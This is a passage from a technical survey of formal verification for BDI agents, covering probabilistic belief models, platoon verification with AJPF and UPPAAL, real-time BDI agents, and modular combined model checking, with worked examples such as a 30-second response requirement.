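The researchers also calculated the maximum probability that the submarine at some point believes all three things: that it has found the pipe, that its thruster works and that it has sent the report. This was 0.73, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 rounded to two decimal places.

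This is lower than 0.81 because, in CAN, reporting counts as achieved once the submarine has carried out the action, even if nothing reaches the operators. In that case the evidence on report_sent goes from (0, 2) to (0, 4), and the submarine has completed its mission but believes it has not sent its report. With the best strategy, this happens on about 8% of missions. A designer who checked only whether the agent completes its tasks would count these missions as successes.

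The model has no separate record of what is on the seabed, since a scan changes only the evidence. A submarine that mistakes a cable for the pipe enters the same state, labelled "believes pipe_found", as one that has found the pipe. Neither figure is therefore the probability that the operators receive a correct report about a real pipe. The 0.73 is the probability of reaching a state with all three labels, and it is also the probability of real success only if the submarine's beliefs are always correct.

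A modeller could add atoms that represent the facts but that no plan checks, and then calculate how often the submarine believes there is a pipe when there is none. This would be tricky because each outcome of an action can change only one atom, so a scan that depends on the real seabed would need several plans or actions. For Fisher's robot, the same technique could distinguish the requests people make from those the robot thinks it has heard.

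### When evidence accumulates

The submarine does not need graded beliefs. The evidence for each atom changes at most once on a mission, so the results depend only on whether the first integer ends up larger than the second. A program with true-or-false beliefs would give the same values of 0, 0.81 and 0.73, as long as its programmer specified that a low scan never produces the belief that the pipe is there.

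Graded beliefs are useful when several readings concern the same fact. In the researchers' second example, a drone photographs patches of wetland after a storm and reports which are flooded. It starts with no evidence about a patch. Each photograph has a 0.8 probability of adding 2 to the evidence for a flood and a 0.2 probability of adding 2 to the evidence against. Suppose the drone took three photographs of the same patch. It would believe the patch was flooded if at least two of them added evidence for a flood. The probability of that is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With true-or-false beliefs that each photograph overwrites, only the last photograph would count, and the probability would remain 0.8.

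This calculation assumes that recognition errors in different photographs are independent. The researchers mention that the drone's image recognition may mistake a mountain pond for a flood. It would probably repeat the mistake in three photographs of the same pond, but the drone would add them up to (6, 0) as independent evidence.

The actual drone program takes one photograph of each patch and sends one report about it. It tests how well the method scales to larger problems. As the number of patches increased, the time to build the MDP on a laptop grew from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours, while checking a property always took less than 0.01 seconds.

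The growth is easy to reconstruct. Each patch involves a photograph and a report with two outcomes each, so n patches lead to 4ⁿ possible sets of final beliefs:

| Patches | Possible sets of final beliefs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |

The MDP has more states than this because it also includes every intermediate step. The number of states explodes even though no patch affects any other and the drone follows the same plans whatever it believes. Building time also rose faster than the number of states. Archibald and colleagues think that matching rules in BigraphER gets harder as the diagrams grow more complex, and they hope that better matching software will help.

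In another experiment, the researchers kept two patches but gave each action more outcomes, such as sightings of different strengths. Four actions with k outcomes each give k⁴ sets of final beliefs, so going from two outcomes to four raises the number from 16 to 256. The number of states grew much more slowly than when they added patches, so a designer can more easily add finer grades of evidence than lengthen the mission.

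Even for the submarine's short mission, building the graph took 170 seconds, while checking it took 0.73 seconds. With AJPF, too, building the graph takes nearly all the time. The paper lists 211 states and 35 transitions for the mission, but at least one figure must be wrong, since reaching 211 states takes at least 210 transitions.

### Why the beliefs are not probabilities

The usual model for an agent that cannot see its whole situation is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Archibald and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding POMDPs. People often cannot put an exact probability on what an agent is unsure of, for instance when information is ambiguous. POMDPs also often require too much computation to be practical for large problems. Evidence pairs make the agent's uncertainty part of an ordinary state, so existing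 PCTL algorithms still work.

The argument about computation is stronger. The designer still needs exact probabilities, since somebody has to decide that a low scan detects the pipe 40% of the time. The designer must also choose the strengths, and changing one of them from 3 to 4 raises the minimum probability of success from 0 to 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that specifying the uncertainties is still difficult. They suggest taking the strengths from historical data, and they have begun to experiment with vision algorithms that attach a probability to what they recognise.

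Probability theory offers one way to choose the strengths. Suppose image recognition is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a flood. It is then four times as likely to report a flood when there is one as when there is not, so each independent report of a flood should multiply the odds of one by 4. Adding 2 to the evidence does this if a lead of d stands for odds of 2ᵈ to 1. The drone's photographs have this strength, perhaps by coincidence. The submarine's strengths follow no obvious rule. A survey that leaves the thruster working adds 3 to the evidence that it works at low depth, 1 at medium depth and 2 at high depth.

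The researchers also assume that the atoms are independent of one another. After a storm, a flood in one patch of wetland makes a flood in the next patch more likely, but evidence about the first patch doesn't change the drone's beliefs about the second. A programmer can write an action that adds evidence about the second patch, but would have to do this for every such connection. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) takes the probabilistic approach, and every test in its programs refers to the agent's subjective beliefs.

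### Stating the 30-second requirement

CAN-verify's English questions about a program concern only its beliefs, but the MDP also contains the agent's intentions. An expert could have BigraphER label the states in which a robot intends to reply, and could then use PRISM to check this part of Fisher's requirement:

P≥0.8[F (B requested ∧ I reply)]

This combines belief, intention and probability, and it covers every order in which the robot might deal with its tasks. The word "whenever" is harder to capture because the program lists all external events in advance and the agent takes up each one once. The check therefore covers a fixed set of requests rather than an endless stream.

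The model also has no clock, and its steps, like those of the Gwendolen interpreter, have no fixed length. Selecting a plan is one step and scanning the seabed is another. A designer might try to assign each action a duration. The group's earlier version of CAN could attach such values to actions, but the 2025 paper leaves them out because of a convention in PRISM and Storm. If there is any chance that the agent never reaches its target, these tools treat the expected time to reach it as infinite. The submarine fails at least 19% of the time, so its expected time to success would be infinite under every strategy. A designer could instead compute the expected time until the mission either succeeds or fails, which is finite, but an average does not show how often the submarine misses a deadline.

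### Working backwards from a belief

*An Algebraic Structuring of Epistemic States for BDI Agents in Uncertain Environments* (Costa, Souza and Ralha, 2026) builds on the evidence pairs in work on planning. It uses the more general form of weighted beliefs from Bauters and colleagues, which allows compound statements. It redefines the operation that adds evidence so that every update has an inverse, just as subtracting 5 undoes adding 5. An agent can then solve an equation to find the input needed to move from one belief state to another, such as from evidence of 10 for a statement to evidence of 20 against it.

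Costa and colleagues use this to plan backwards. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot starts from the beliefs it wants to end with, removes the effects of the last action, and repeats this until it reaches its present beliefs. A verification tool could use the same step. It could start from a belief the submarine should never hold, such as a false belief that it has sent a report, and work out which earlier evidence would lead to that belief without first building every state. Costa and colleagues have not tried this, and they leave the question of how much computation their operation needs to future work.

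## A vehicle platoon with deadlines

A step in the submarine's model, or in a graph from AJPF, has no fixed length in seconds. Timing matters in a platoon, a convoy of vehicles that follow one another automatically, because the leader has to know, for instance, how long to wait for a joining vehicle before closing the gap again. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to check what each vehicle's agent believes and does, and the timed-automaton checker UPPAAL to check how long the manoeuvres take. They argued that both results hold for the whole system.

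### Joining and leaving

A professional driver steers the lead vehicle. Each vehicle behind it controls its own speed and steering, and has a Gwendolen agent that makes decisions and exchanges messages with the leader. A vehicle joins in the middle as follows:

1. Its agent asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader tells that vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres, and sends its agreement once the gap is open.
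3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches speed control to automatic and closes up on the vehicle ahead.
5. When the distance is below 20 metres, the agent switches steering to automatic and reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells the vehicle behind to shorten its gap to about 5 metres, and then confirms that the manoeuvre is over.

The distances come from a preprint of the study, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues' *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016). To leave the platoon, an agent requests permission, waits for it, and widens the gap to the vehicle ahead. It then switches both controls to manual, the driver changes lane, and the agent reports to the leader.

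The leader handles one request at a time. Otherwise, a vehicle might widen its gap to leave while the one behind it widened its own gap to let another vehicle join. If the first vehicle left before the new one had joined, the platoon would have one very large gap, and closing it could cause a crash with the joining vehicle.

### Beliefs that must come before actions

The first safety requirement is that a vehicle starts to change lane only after the leader has agreed. With shorter names than in the original, the formula for AJPF is:

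□(G join → (¬D change_lane W B agreed))

D means that the agent performs an action, and W is the weak "until", which is also true if the agreement never comes. Kamali and colleagues write their other safety properties in a simpler form, "if the agent never believes p, it never does a":

| Action | Belief without which the agent never does it |
|---|---|
| Switch speed control to automatic | It has changed lane |
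| Switch speed control to automatic | The leader has agreed |
| Switch steering to automatic | It is close enough to the vehicle ahead |
| Switch speed control to manual, when leaving | The leader has agreed to its leaving |

The simpler form is weaker than the one with W. An agent that switched on automatic steering too early, and only later came to believe it was close enough, would still satisfy the steering property. Kamali and colleagues point out that they could have written all the properties with W. The program would probably pass these stricter versions too, at least for joining, because its plans list the required beliefs as conditions.

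They also proved that the agent makes progress. If the leader always agrees after a request, and the vehicle is not yet in the right lane, the agent eventually starts the lane change. These formulas mostly use the agent's goals and actions to represent its intentions. Because a human driver carries out the lane change, the proofs cover the agent's instruction to change lane but not a driver who pulls in early.

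Checking every combination of incoming messages and sensor reports was infeasible, so the researchers gave the agent only those that a real vehicle and its radio link could plausibly produce. The check then took about 20 minutes, although the preprint and the conclusion of the published version give the time as about 12 hours. As with the cruise control, the proof does not cover the inputs left out.

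### Timing the manoeuvres

For UPPAAL, the researchers modelled a leader and three other vehicles, each with a clock. They took the duration of each step from an engineering analysis of the controllers:

| Step | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Open or shorten a gap | 5 to 15 |
| Change lane | 15 to 25 |
| Close up on the vehicle ahead | 5 to 15 |
| Switch steering control, or switch speed control to manual | 0 |

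The two main timing properties were:

A□(join_completed → 50 ≤ time ≤ 90)

A□(leave_completed → 30 ≤ time ≤ 50)

A□ means the same as AG. UPPAAL verified these and several other properties in under 3 seconds. The verification was fast because the leader handles one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events.

The limits do not match the durations in the table. A join consists of opening the gap, changing lane, closing up and shortening the gap again, which take 30 to 70 seconds in total. Leaving takes 20 to 40 seconds. If the model contained no other delays, a join could take 40 seconds, and UPPAAL would have found the first formula false. The model presumably includes further delays, perhaps for messages, or uses figures that differ from the published ones. Anyone relying on the 90-second limit would need to find out which.

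Both formulas also apply only to manoeuvres that succeed, so a platoon that nobody ever managed to join would satisfy the first formula. In the model, a driver may fail to change lane, and the leader then stops waiting and closes the gap.

UPPAAL also showed that whenever a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the chosen place has already opened its gap, which the joining agent cannot see for itself. AJPF had shown that the agent does not start a lane change before it believes that the leader has agreed. Both tools were needed to establish that, if this belief arises only from a genuine message, the agent starts a lane change only when there is a gap to move into.

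### Joining the two proofs

In principle, one could write all the requirements in a single logic with clocks, beliefs and intentions, and build a checker for it. Kamali and colleagues decided against this because a certifier needs a proof about the actual program, and AJPF is too slow to run a whole platoon. Instead they proved a theorem of this form:

```
agent 1, with untimed models of its vehicle and messages, satisfies φ
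agent 2, with untimed models of its vehicle and messages, satisfies φ
the timed system, with simplified agents, satisfies ψ
---------------------------------------------------------------------
the whole system satisfies φ ∧ ψ
```

Here φ concerns beliefs, goals and actions, while ψ concerns time. An untimed model is a timed automaton without its clock conditions. For example, "a reply arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "a reply arrives eventually". Removing these conditions can add runs but never removes any, so any property AJPF proves for all runs of the untimed model also holds for the timed one. Each agent's beliefs concern only that agent, so the separate results can be combined.

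For the last premise, the researchers reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs. AJPF produced a graph of 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm deleted the agent's intentions and internal beliefs and merged states that then looked the same, which left 34 states. The researchers then built a UPPAAL automaton with 29 locations by hand from these states. They assume that an agent's reasoning takes no time, so the simplified agent has the same timing as the original.

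### What could make the argument unsound

The theorem fails if the untimed model lacks something that happens on the road. This happened in the first version, where every request to change lane was followed by a report that the vehicle had done so. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not reveal this because no lane change failed in the model. The researchers noticed the problem in a driving simulator and corrected both the model and the agent.

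Such an omission can affect both halves of the proof, because the simplified agent comes from AJPF's runs with the same model. The published version still leaves out communication failures. A real platoon would dissolve if its radio links became unreliable, but the verified program has no procedure for this. When the researchers added procedures for delayed messages, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

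The assumption about reasoning time may also be false. A smooth join uses five of the agent's plans. If a busy processor took two seconds to select each one, the manoeuvre would last ten seconds longer than UPPAAL calculated. A mistake in the hand-built automaton could invalidate the timing results without affecting anything in AJPF.

Finally, the theorem covers only requirements that split into φ and ψ. Kamali and colleagues allow ◊≤5 finish ∧ B started, but not ◊≤5 B started or B ◊≤5 finish. Even if AJPF proves that the agent eventually believes the leader has agreed, and UPPAAL proves that the leader sends its agreement within 15 seconds, the agent might form that belief after the 15 seconds are up. Fisher's 30-second requirement sets this kind of deadline on a belief and an intention.

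Keeping the two proofs separate makes the system easier to extend. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that checks for free space before a lane change. Since the order of messages to and from the agent stayed the same, they reused the AJPF results and reran only UPPAAL, now with four vehicles and a leader. The limits on joining and leaving still held. They also showed that each manoeuvre is completed in at least one run, so the timing formulas do not hold merely because no vehicle ever joins or leaves.

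### An agent that checks its own schedule

The platoon's agents have no deadlines in their programs. *RT-BDI* (Alzetta and colleagues, 2020) built real-time scheduling into the reasoning cycle of a BDI agent, but only the agent's individual tasks had deadlines. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) extended deadlines to goals. It also gave each goal a priority and each action in a plan a start time and a duration.

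The agent first looks for a stored plan that will achieve the goal by its deadline. If there is none, it calls a planning program to produce one. The plan then joins the agent's active intentions. Before it runs, a lower layer checks whether the processor can complete the plan's tasks on time alongside those already under way. If it cannot, the agent has to reconsider an intention it has already adopted.

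This happened in a test based on a video game, where one agent controlled two robots that collect resources. The planner found a plan that took 600 time units and met every deadline. It had assumed that both robots could always act at once, but in the fourth step their actions together needed more computing capacity than was available, so the agent could not carry out the plan.

The check covers the time that tasks take, but not the time the agent spends searching for a plan or running its reasoning cycle, so it sets no limit on the reasoning time that the platoon proof assumes is zero. The implementation also responds to outside events only after all the tasks already scheduled have finished. If someone spoke to such a robot at the start of a 40-second task, it would miss Fisher's deadline before registering the request. Traldi and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They tested the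 architecture in simulated scenarios and did not formally verify it.

### Revising intentions that have dates

A scheduler determines whether the agent has enough computing capacity for its plans. The logic of van Zee and colleagues instead addresses which intentions an agent should keep when a new one conflicts with them. In this logic, an intention is an action paired with a time.

The logic separates what the agent believes possible from what it expects to happen if it carries out its intentions. Its intentions are coherent if its beliefs do not rule out carrying them all out. The agent must accept a new intention that is achievable on its own, even if that means dropping every older one. The resulting set must be coherent, and the agent may not drop more intentions than this requires.

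Suppose the household robot Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. It then receives an instruction to buy cleaning equipment at time 1.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old intentions | Buy food | Cook |
| New intention | | Buy cleaning equipment |
| Result | | Buy cleaning equipment |

Bobby has to drop cooking because it can intend only one action at a time. It also has to drop buying food because it cannot afford both purchases. The only coherent set that includes the new intention contains nothing else.

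The first Bobby had much the same fault. The rules assume that another part of the system has already decided to accept the instruction. They prevent contradictions and unnecessary losses, but they give Bobby no way to determine that dinner matters more than a mop.

The rules can also have an alarming result. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, and the new instruction is to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. If robbing a bank at time 1 is the only way to pay for both, the two intentions are coherent, so Bobby keeps them and comes to believe that it will rob a bank, even though it does not intend to. The designer can prevent this by giving Bobby the belief that it will never rob a bank, or by removing the action, but both require somebody to think of bank robbery in advance.

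Satisfiability in this logic is decidable because a formula mentions only finitely many times, so a computer needs to consider only trees up to the latest of them. However, the times are steps rather than seconds, and every action takes exactly one step. The logic stores intentions in a list outside the logical language, so a designer can record that Bobby intends to reply at time 30, but cannot write a formula that requires Bobby to have formed this intention by time 5.

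### Deadlines without probabilities

Neither approach gives the probability that an agent will come to believe or intend something by a deadline. Traldi and colleagues set deadlines for achieving goals, and van Zee and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic effects. Later work on intentions includes probability. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic for Reasoning about Bounded Policies* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic, interpreted over Markov decision processes, for checking whether an agent's intentions are coherent. Satisfiability is decidable, and model checking is PSPACE-complete. The probabilities in this logic concern the outcomes of the agent's policies, not how soon the agent forms an intention. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, also by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, extends the theory of revision to stochastic settings.

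Research from 2025 still tends to treat clocks separately from attitudes such as belief and intention. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) simplify timed models of several agents and check them in UPPAAL, using a simplified Estonian voting system as their example. They use a timed version of CTL, which has no operators for belief or intention. Cao's BPICTL has those operators but no clocks. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists "deadline checking" as a direction for future research. A learned model would predict when a goal is about to become unreachable, so that the agent can stop in time. This would help a running agent but would not prove anything about it beforehand.

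The platoon study suggests a more direct route to Fisher's requirement. When the algorithm simplifies an agent, it turns beliefs about incoming messages into ordinary labels, so UPPAAL could already measure how soon a vehicle registers the leader's agreement. The algorithm deletes intentions, but an engineer could change it to keep the label for one of them. This would still leave out the 80%, because the UPPAAL model doesn't specify how often a lane change fails or which durations are likely within the range it gives for each step. Adding these figures would make the model a probabilistic timed automaton, like the one for the radio protocol that gives up after three attempts.

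## Building a combined model checker from existing ones

The platoon proof does not cover a deadline that applies to a belief. Konur, Fisher and Schewe had already described a way to check formulas with such deadlines, first in a 2009 report and then in their 2013 article. Their method runs existing checkers in turn on a single formula, and each one evaluates only the operators it was built for. A designer who has one checker for probabilities and another for beliefs needs only a short program to pass results between them.

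The method extends earlier work on simpler logics. In 2000, Franceschet, Montanari and de Rijke's *Model Checking for Combined Logics* dealt with systems whose parts run on very different time scales, such as days and seconds. Their fuller account, *Model checking for combined logics with an application to mobile systems*, is about programs and devices that move between places on a network.

### Three ways to combine two logics

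Suppose we want to combine LTL with the belief operator B. We also need the operator X, where X p means that p is true at the next step.

Temporalization, written LTL(belief), puts time on the outside, so each moment contains its own separate model of what the agent believes. The logic allows F B goal but not B F goal, because no temporal operator may occur inside a belief. Franceschet and colleagues use a temporalization to describe a bank with a security door, with each moment containing a model of places instead of beliefs. One of their rules, in simplified notation, is AG(refused → AX outside), which means that if the door refuses entry, the client is outside it at the next step.

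Fusion, written LTL ⊕ belief, lets the operators occur in any order, so B F goal is also a formula. Time arrows and belief arrows connect the same states, as they did for the delivery robot, so evaluating a formula can involve following a time arrow, then a belief arrow, then another time arrow. The logic does not require the two kinds of arrow to be related.

The product, written LTL ⊗ belief, has the same formulas as the fusion but allows fewer models. Every state is a pair of a moment and a possible world, like a square on a grid. Time moves along the rows, and belief arrows stay within a column. Taking a time step and then a belief arrow leads to the same squares as taking the belief arrow first, so X B p and B X p always have the same truth value.

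| Combination | F B goal | B F goal | X B p ↔ B X p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporalization | A formula | Not a formula | Not a formula |
| Fusion | A formula | A formula | True in some models |
| Product | A formula | A formula | True in every model |

The equivalence in the last column is wrong for a robot with sensors. Just before the delivery robot bumps into the glass, it does not believe that the door will be shut at the next step, but at the next step it will believe that the door is shut. In a product, the belief arrows between worlds are the same at every moment, so the robot can never find out which world it is in. Fisher's robot has to learn that someone has made a request, so its designer needs a fusion or a temporalization.

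### Searching for a model and checking a given one

Most early research on combined logics was about satisfiability and proof. For fusions and temporalizations, if an algorithm can test satisfiability in each component logic, there is usually one for the combination too. Products are much harder, even when the components are simple. The standard example of such a component is S5, the logic of knowledge obtained by adding to KD45 the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

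| Logic | Difficulty of testing satisfiability |
|---|---|
| S5 | NP-complete |
| S5 ⊗ S5 | NEXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| S5 ⊗ S5 ⊗ S5 | Undecidable |
| LTL ⊗ LTL | Undecidable, and no program can even list all the valid formulas |

Some formulas of S5 ⊗ S5 ⊗ S5 are true only in infinite models, so a program that tried larger and larger finite models might never stop. The source of the difficulty is easier to see with LTL ⊗ LTL. A grid with a "next" operator in each direction can record a complete computation, with each row showing the computer's memory at one step and the row above showing it at the following step. A formula can require every row to follow correctly from the one below. Testing whether such a formula is satisfiable can then amount to deciding whether a program runs for ever, which no algorithm can do in general.

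A model checker has to examine only one given finite model, so the satisfiability results in this table don't make it hopeless to combine four kinds of operator. A product of three structures with 100 states each has a million states, but the checker can go through all of them and stop. Konur and colleagues therefore argue that model checking is feasible even for products, which people who build theorem provers tend to avoid.

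### From the inside of the formula outwards

The combined checker works as follows:

1. It lists the parts of the formula, shortest first. If several operators from the same logic are nested directly inside one another, it treats them as one part.
2. It takes the next part and replaces everything inside it that it has already evaluated with a label. Only operators from a single logic are left.
3. It passes this shortened formula to the checker for that logic, along with the states and the arrows that logic uses.
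4. It adds a new label to every state where the checker finds the shortened formula true.
5. It repeats this until it has evaluated the whole formula.

The combined checker evaluates "and" and "not" itself. For B F goal, a temporal checker first labels the states where F goal is true with q, and the belief checker then receives only B q.

Franceschet and colleagues proved the method correct for logics whose arrows simply join one state to another. Konur and colleagues extended it to arrows that carry probabilities or clock conditions. They thought it might sometimes be possible to translate such models into ordinary graphs, but that the graphs would probably be too large. The algorithm barely changes, because only the component checkers examine the arrows.

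If each component checker always stops and gives correct answers, so does the combined one. Konur and colleagues also prove a result about its speed. Let C₁ and C₂ be the times that the component checkers need, |M| the size of the model and |ψ| the length of the formula. The combined checker then takes time

O(max{C₁(|M|, |ψ|), C₂(|M|, |ψ|)})

The combined model checker is slower than its slower component by at most a constant factor. This result requires that the model be finite, with every state listed explicitly, and that the time each component needs grow at least in proportion to the length of the formula. It holds mainly because labels keep the total length of the shortened formulas below 2|ψ|, however deeply the operators are nested.

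The proof has a small gap. It allows |S| · |T| steps for selecting the states each checker needs, where |S| is the number of states and |T| the number of arrows. An ordinary CTL checker takes time proportional to |S| + |T| for a given formula, so the selection could take longer than the checking. Franceschet and colleagues solve this by selecting the states in a single search that takes time proportional to |S| + |T|.

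The bound is less reassuring for products, because |M| is then the size of the combined grid. Two CTL structures with a thousand states each produce a grid of a million states.

Franceschet and colleagues also wrote a combined checker in C for two copies of CTL and ran it on a 300 MHz workstation. Checking a fixed formula in a fusion on a square grid took 0.09 seconds for 1,024 states and about two minutes for just over a million, so time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. They then kept the grid at about 65,000 states and tested formulas with twenty nested operators. Checking took 1.9 seconds when all twenty belonged to the same copy of CTL, but 5.6 seconds when they alternated between the copies, because the program then had to pass labels back and forth nineteen times.

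### Checking the 30-second requirement

We can now run the algorithm by hand on the version of Fisher's requirement in which the deadline applies to forming the intention and the 80% is a frequency. With steps of 10 seconds, 30 seconds is three steps:

AG(asked → P≥0.8[(¬I reply) U≤3 (B requested ∧ I reply)])

Suppose that in each step the robot registers an outstanding request with probability 0.6. Once it has done so, it forms the intention to reply with probability 0.9 per step. Five states are enough for a model:

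| State | Facts true there | Belief arrows to | Intention arrows to | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | None | Quiet | All five states | Quiet 0.9, Asked 0.1 |
| Asked | asked, requested | Quiet | All five states | Heard 0.6, Asked 0.4 |
| Heard | requested | Heard | All five states | Ready 0.9, Heard 0.1 |
| Ready | requested | Ready | Answered | Answered 1 |
| Answered | requested, reply | Answered | All five states | Quiet 1 |

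In the state Asked, someone has spoken, but the robot has not registered it and wrongly believes all is quiet. Intention arrows to all five states mean the robot has no particular intention.

The belief checker first evaluates `B requested`. It finds the formula true in Heard, Ready and Answered, and the combined checker labels these states "believes". The intention checker finds `I reply` true only in Ready, which gets the label "intends" and is therefore the only state with both labels.

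The probabilistic checker now has to evaluate an ordinary PCTL formula on an ordinary Markov chain. In the query language of PRISM, which accepts both labels and step limits, the formula is:

```
P>=0.8 [ !"intends" U<=3 ("believes" & "intends") ]
```

The checker works backwards from the deadline, as it did for the delivery robot:

| Steps left | Asked | Heard | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
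| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.999 | 1 |

With three steps left, the probability for Asked is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.594 + 0.216 = 0.81. The first term is for the case where the robot registers the request in the first step and then has two chances to form the intention. The second is for the case where it misses the request in the first step. Since 0.81 is more than 0.8, the checker labels Asked as a state where the probability is high enough. "Asked" is true in no other state, so the part after AG holds everywhere and the robot meets the requirement.

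If the probability of forming the intention is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the sum is 0.5865 + 0.204 = 0.7905, and the robot fails. For an unknown probability q, the sum is 1.44q − 0.6q², so the robot passes only if q is at least about 0.873. Finding such expressions by computer is called parametric model checking. *Verification and External Parameter Inference* (2025) describes how engineers can combine probabilistic model checking with statistical methods that use data from logs and monitors to improve a model's probabilities. A designer would need good data here, because a small error in q could change whether the robot passes.

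The result also depends on the length of a step. Each step in this model lasts 10 seconds, and the robot cannot register a request and form an intention in the same step. If each step lasts one second instead, probabilities of about 0.088 for registering the request and 0.206 for forming the intention give the same 0.6 and 0.9 over ten seconds. The probability of meeting the deadline then rises to 0.89, and the robot that failed with 0.85 now passes with 0.87. A correct checker can therefore pass or fail the same robot, depending on the step length the modeller chose.

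In this version of the requirement, time and probability never occur inside a belief or an intention, so a temporalization is enough. If the deadline were part of what the robot intends, the designer would need a fusion, and the probabilistic checker would have to run before the intention checker and provide an answer for every state. By default, PRISM evaluates a query like this one from the initial state, but its filters can return values for other states.

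### The combinations worked out in 2009

Konur and colleagues apply the method to knowledge combined with four logics of time. One of these, TCTL, is a version of CTL with deadlines measured by clocks.

| Combination | What it adds to knowledge | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| CTL ⊕ S5 | Branching futures | Polynomial time |
| LTL ⊕ S5 | Single runs | Polynomial memory |
| PCTL ⊕ S5 | Probabilities, on an MDP | Polynomial time |
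| TCTL ⊕ S5, restricted | Clocks | Polynomial memory |

All four results follow from what was already known about the components. Other researchers had developed several ways to check the combination of CTL and knowledge but had not stated the problem's complexity. For probability and knowledge, Delgado and Benevides had designed a new logic and described how to extend PRISM to check it. The general theorem gives the same polynomial bound without a new algorithm.

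The restriction on TCTL rules out a deadline inside a deadline. A timed automaton can reach the same location, its equivalent of a state, with many different clock readings, and a formula about deadlines may be true for some readings and false for others, so a label on the location cannot record whether it holds. To evaluate a single deadline inside a knowledge operator, as in K EF≤10 p (the agent knows that p can happen within 10 time units), the checker must determine whether EF≤10 p holds at every location the agent cannot tell apart from the starting one. Konur and colleagues do not explain how to do this, but all clocks read zero at the start, so an engineer could run the timed checker again from each of those locations.

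None of the worked examples contains intention. Konur and colleagues say their method could cover it, among other aspects, but that they left out such examples for lack of space. The omission is minor for model checking, because a checker evaluates the intention operator I by following arrows between states, as it does for knowledge, so replacing S5 with a logic of intention doesn't change the algorithm. The 2013 article adds a case study, which Konur and colleagues present as evidence that the approach is feasible.

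### Where the arrows come from

Intention causes difficulty earlier, when someone builds the model. Each state of the system includes a local state for each agent. Under the standard rule for knowledge, an arrow for an agent joins two states if that agent's local state is the same in both. A computer can work out these arrows from a description of the system. No comparable rule exists for intentions, or for beliefs that may be false.

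In the five-state model, the arrows were chosen to fit the story. Suppose another modeller thinks that a robot that has registered a request already intends to reply, and draws the intention arrow from Heard to Answered alone. The requirement then holds as soon as the robot reaches Heard, and its probability rises from 0.81 to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, even though the robot's behaviour and the transition probabilities have not changed. The theorem guarantees that the answer is correct for the model, but not that the arrows describe the robot accurately.

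Similarly, because the operators in a fusion are independent, the fusion does not guarantee rules that link them. Rao and Georgeff wanted agents to be aware of their own intentions, so that I φ implies B I φ. The five-state model obeys this rule, but only because of how its arrows were drawn. A designer who wants the rule to hold has to test for it separately.

One solution is to do without the arrows for belief and intention. The algorithm needs only a label on each state where the robot believes or intends something, so a look-up in the agent's program can replace the belief checker and the intention checker. The Liverpool group's export from AJPF to PRISM worked this way. However, the designer can no longer use formulas like B F goal.

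The set of states must also be finite, and the arrows between them fixed. If an agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed so far, even model checking can be undecidable. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* proves this for some combinations that include probability.

Combining logics also does not reduce the state explosion problem, which Franceschet and colleagues leave to other techniques. They assume that somebody has already described the system as a combination of simpler structures, which is not always possible. For example, some models with two S5 relations are not products of two S5 models.

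### Probability and seconds in one operator

Fisher's requirement sets its deadline in seconds, and the hand calculation avoided this by counting steps. One might expect to get real seconds by adding TCTL to the combination. But a fusion only nests complete operators from each logic, and P≥0.8[F≤30s ready] is a single operator that contains both a probability and a clock deadline. A designer with TCTL ⊕ PCTL could write these formulas instead:

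- P≥0.8[F AF≤30s ready]: with a probability of at least 80%, the robot at some point reaches a state from which it is certain to be ready within 30 seconds. That point may be tomorrow.
- AF≤30s P≥0.8[F ready]: within 30 seconds, the robot is certain to reach a state from which it has at least an 80% chance of being ready at some time.

Neither formula requires an 80% chance of being ready within 30 seconds. Some existing logics, such as PTCTL, have an operator that can express this requirement. In their 2009 slides, Fisher and colleagues ask whether a product of TCTL and PCTL, or even a fusion with extra constraints, could reproduce such an operator, but they leave the question open.

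A practical alternative is to use a checker for probabilistic timed automata as one of the components. If the robot's beliefs and intentions depend only on its location and not on the clock readings, other components can first label the locations with them. The timed checker then evaluates the deadline and the probability together. This fits the version of the requirement above in which belief and intention are the innermost operators. It also avoids having to choose between one-second and ten-second steps. However, it requires an existing checker for the hardest part of the combination, and the modular method was supposed to make such a checker unnecessary.

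### From the theorem to a tool

In 2009, Konur and colleagues wrote that they were working on a tool. Fisher (2009) said in his slides that October, *VPS @ Liverpool*, that the aim was to verify complex combinations in practice by putting existing checkers together. He called "putting everything together" the big problem.

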